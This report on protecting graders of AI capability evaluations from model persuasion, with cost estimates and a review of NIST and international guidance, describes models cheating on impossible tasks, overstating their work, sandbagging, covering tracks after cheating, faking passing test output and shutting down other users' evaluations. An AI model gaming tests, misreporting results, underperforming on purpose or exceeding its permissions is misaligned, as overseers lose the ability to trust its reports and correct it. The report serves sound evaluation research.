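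A few impossible tasks in the tuning set help to find loopholes, because any pass on one means that the model cheated or the grading is faulty. NIST describes researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated on most of them.

### One disputed run

In one run, the model moves the payment service and passes the hidden tests. It writes in its closing message that the script for undoing the move works flawlessly. The editor removes this claim but tells the judges where to find the script. One judge runs it, sees no error and marks the requirement as met. The other notices that a data table is missing afterwards and marks the requirement as not met.

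An engineer who has seen neither verdict runs the script, confirms that the table is missing, and records the requirement as not met. The engineer then receives the reasoning trace, where the model wrote that the task description exempts temporary data. This claim can be checked, and the description does contain the exemption. The missing table holds only temporary data, so the engineer changes the mark to a pass and logs the reason. The engineer receives the closing message last, and it does not change the mark. The rubric had left out the exemption, so the evaluator corrects the rubric and has the other three runs of the task marked again.

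When two engineers disagree, each lists the facts behind their mark, and a third engineer checks those facts without knowing who listed them. If nobody can settle the disagreement, the run counts as unresolved.

### The score and the report

Suppose 66 of the 120 runs in the first group succeed, 22 of the 48 in the second, and 9 of the 32 in the third, with another 3 unresolved. The overall success rate is then between 48.5% and 50%. Because the dangerous error is a score that is too low, the developer should use the higher figure and add the safeguards.

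Without shielding, the result could easily have been different. The two groups that need a judge or an engineer contain 46 failures. If confident reports raised the false positive rate by 20 points, as invented progress did for some judges, about 9 more runs would pass and the score would be 53%. If modest reports made graders miss 20% of the 31 successes, the score would fall to about 45%. The score would stay below the threshold even if the unresolved runs were counted as passes, and the model would be released without the safeguards.

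The evaluator publishes the score after each release of information, the range of scores possible given the unresolved runs, and the results under each way of counting cheating. It also publishes the LLM judges' error rates, the measured persuasion effect and the log of changed marks. It discloses who paid for the evaluation and who could change or remove text in the report. Publishing every transcript would let outsiders check the marks but would reveal the tasks, so the evaluator publishes only the transcripts of tasks it won't use again and lets a second evaluator inspect the rest.

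### What shielding costs

The estimates below cover people's time only.

| Work | Hours without shielding | Hours with shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rubrics and rules | 40 | 60 |
| Preparing grading files | 0 | 72 |
| Marking runs to check the LLM judges | 18 | 36 |
| Grading the 32 runs in the third group | 96 | 192 |
| Building and grading planted cases | 0 | 80 |
| Reviewing transcripts for cheating | 50 | 50 |
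| Settling disputes | 6 | 30 |
| **Total** | **210** | **520** |

Shielding makes the work take about two and a half times as long. The largest increase is in the engineers' time. The table is based on the assumptions that they need four hours per run instead of three, because they stop to record a judgement at each stage, and that a second engineer marks half of the runs.

Even 80 hours of planted cases provide only a rough check on the engineers. If they correctly failed all eight planted failures, their actual false positive rate could still be as high as 37%. The LLM judges can mark hundreds of planted cases for little money, so the evaluator will know much more about the judges' errors than about the engineers'.

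### When the system lowers its own score

A model can lower its score by describing finished work as a rough prototype or by insisting that a task is impossible. The protocol can handle this if its rules apply equally to claims that would raise the score and claims that would lower it. An editor who deletes boasts but keeps apologies, because they look like honest admissions, would bias the score downwards. Even sincere doubts deserve little weight. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, reports that in more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, most agents could not tell which tasks they would complete correctly.

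Sandbagging is harder to handle because the work itself gets worse, so even a well-shielded grader correctly records a failure. A protocol built to catch inflated claims can miss this, because an evaluator who rechecks surprising passes but accepts modest failures will never examine the sandbagged runs. Checking failures closely would help, but a deliberate mistake can look like an ordinary one. The evaluation is meant to measure the model's real capability, and *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is defined relative to that capability, which may be unknown.

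Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well investigators could detect models that underperform on purpose. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers prove that the models had the ability. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team examined the models for 160 person-hours without knowing which was which. It identified one sandbagging model, missed the other, and wrongly labeled all three normal models as sandbagging. After 80 more hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

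Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. The same training sometimes improved normal models too, so a jump in performance didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This limitation matters less in a capability evaluation, where the evaluator mainly wants to know what the model can do.

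The best response to sandbagging is therefore to train a copy of the model on a few good solutions to the tuning tasks and test it again. But outside evaluators often lack the access needed to train a model. Taylor and colleagues could take their demonstrations from a stronger model, but the most capable model available has no stronger model to learn from, so engineers might have to spend days writing demonstrations by hand. Their tests also had clear correct answers, and they warn that models trained to hide abilities behind a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag on their own. Training the models on other tests, where they were not sandbagging, did not help.

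Other methods fit the fifty tasks poorly. Psychologists detect faked memory loss with two-choice questions, on which a person who knows nothing should get about half right. Luck alone would produce 15 or fewer correct answers out of 50 only about 3 times in 1,000, so such a score suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models instructed to underperform, but did not find the expected below-chance scores. The follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), found that one model mostly chose answers by their position in the list. Long software tasks have no such chance level anyway, so a model that can't do them and one that won't both score zero.

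Developers also search transcripts for signs of sandbagging. According to *Sandbagging*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 1,000 evaluation transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusal or deliberate inaccuracy. This can catch a model that reasons openly about underperforming. But finding no such signs is weak evidence that a model isn't imitating a less capable one, since transcript analysis failed to detect this in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues.

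A developer's safeguards can also cause a low score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a test on which Claude Fable 5 passed 22% of tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 24%, and argues that Anthropic's safety measures had made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. The evaluator should ask for a version without safeguards and state which version it tested.

### When the operator has to talk to the model

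To find out what a model can do at its best, an operator has to try different prompts and tools, read what went wrong and try again. The model may explain that it ran out of memory or that the task is broken. These explanations can be true and useful. But an operator who believes a false one may drop a good task or stop looking for a better setup, which affects the score even though the operator doesn't mark any runs.

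In the example, the operator may talk with the model only during the 30 tuning tasks. The setup is then frozen, and a program starts all 200 final runs. A task can be dropped only if someone who hasn't read the model's explanation confirms the fault. The operator also logs every change to the setup and its effect on the results, as the network recommends.

This protects the final runs but may underestimate the model. A setup that worked on the tuning tasks may fail on a final task because of a problem that an operator could have fixed in a minute. A model could also sandbag during tuning so that the operator chooses a poor setup. A second operator, working separately on the same tuning tasks, might find a better one, but the model can mislead both operators in the same way.

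### When the system writes the records

A software agent leaves test results, log files and comments in its code. An editor who treats all of these as records of what happened may be repeating the model's own claims. The model may also interfere with the records. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model tried to cover its tracks after cheating. A model can also do damage by accident. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a researcher asked an earlier version of that model to end one evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations that other users were running.

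The evaluator should record commands and outputs with software outside the environment the model controls, then rerun the finished program on a clean machine. METR's *June 2026 progress report* concludes that disabling or fooling monitors would be very hard for the models available at the time, but newer models have come out since. NIST has presented tools that pick out each claim an AI system makes and check it against the cited source. An LLM judge does the checking, so the evaluator has to test that judge as well.

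Even a perfect recording can mislead. For example, if the model writes a program that prints "all tests passed" without running any tests, the recording will include that line. Rerunning the work exposes this when the result is a working program, but when the result is a redesign proposal that relies on the model's reported measurements, an engineer has to take those measurements again.

### Who pays the evaluator

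The developer in the example pays the evaluator and can refuse to hire it again. In an experiment described earlier, forensic experts leaned towards the side they believed had hired them. Hiding the model's name from graders does not address this bias, because the evaluator still chooses the tasks, the computing budget and the wording of the conclusion. An evaluator that wants to please the developer could keep the score below the threshold by choosing a small computing budget, even if the graders marked every answer honestly.

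Business ties can also affect results even when the evaluator doesn't intend to please the developer. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) worry about companies, such as Scale AI, that sell training data to developers and also rank their models. They trained one copy of a model on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had GPT-4o and Claude compare the two. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred the GPT-4o-trained copy only 39% of the time. The judges stood in for companies' human staff, so the experiment simulates the problem and is not evidence that any company has done this.

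The concern also applies to government testing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark in October 2026 through a partnership with the US government's AI testing centre. Agencies are meant to use the benchmark to judge how risky models are, so they should know which developers are Scale's customers.

Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a statement of their financial interests. METR's practice is another partial remedy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control. METR also states in the report that, except where noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our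 conclusions".

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for access, and has reason to worry that a harsh report will keep it from being invited back. A public body could remove much of this pressure by assigning evaluators and requiring developers to admit them. But the public body might have its own reasons to want a particular result, and specialists may hope to work for the developer later. A second evaluator, paid by someone else, could re-mark stored runs, but would still be limited to the tasks the first one chose.

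### When full shielding is worth the cost

Arguably, an evaluator should spend the extra 310 hours only when a high-stakes decision depends on the score. In the example, the programs alone limit how much persuasion could change the score. Because 66 runs passed hidden tests, the score would be 33% if graders failed all 80 other runs and 73% if they passed them all. With a threshold of 80%, nothing the model said could have changed the decision.

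The choice of tasks also introduces random error. If success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 40 points, a test of fifty tasks measures the model's ability on similar tasks only to within about 11 points, while the persuasion effects calculated earlier are 3 to 5 points. An evaluator with a limited budget might therefore learn more by adding tasks than by shielding the graders.

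Chance errors shrink as the evaluator adds tasks, but persuasion keeps pushing the score in the same direction. Comparing two models on the same tasks cancels out much of the variation between tasks, but not a difference in how persuasively the models write. Evaluators also can't know beforehand whether a score will land near a threshold.

Most of the work in the full protocol comes after the runs, so the evaluator can wait to decide whether to use it. In every evaluation, the evaluator should fix the rubrics in advance, keep graders away from the model, and record runs outside the model's control. Hiding the model's name and automatically deleting its closing message take very little extra time. If the first results show that persuasion could change the decision that relies on the evaluation, new graders can mark the stored runs under the full protocol. Given this option, reserving the full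 protocol for important thresholds seems right. The protocol does not address sandbagging, which needs a separate budget.

### What current guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty and guard against cheating, and warns that automated benchmarks are less effective for subjective tasks. The Princeton comment adds that the draft lists releasing transcripts as an "emerging practice" and asks for "qualified claims". None of these three descriptions mentions blinding graders or the evaluator's financial ties to the developer.

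The international network completed its own guidance in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first such document. The guidance builds on NIST's draft and covers graders in more detail. It advises evaluators to compare LLM judges with human graders, and also to "check for the bias and calibration of the grader", consider using several judges, and keep logs of the judges' work as well as the model's. An evaluator following this advice could discover that a judge is easily persuaded, but the guidance doesn't tell evaluators to test for it.

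The network asks evaluators to read transcripts, "particularly transcripts of failed runs or anomalous outputs". This helps find broken tasks and might reveal some sandbagging. It is less suited to finding persuasion, because when a system fools the grader into passing a failed run, the run is recorded as an ordinary success. Evaluators should therefore also read a random sample of passes.

The guidance calls outside evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI", but it doesn't cover who should pay them, who may edit their reports, or what to withhold from graders. Its scope partly explains these omissions. It excludes tests of agents and assessments that need expert graders, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. The fifty tasks involve an agent throughout and expert graders for the hardest part.

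Another official effort, a NIST programme described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, tests models on data they have not seen in advance. Like the double-blind pilot described earlier, it doesn't shield graders from what the model writes. The White House said on August 3, 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported the next day that the White House had disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics, so outsiders could not tell whether the framework protected graders or required evaluators to be independent.
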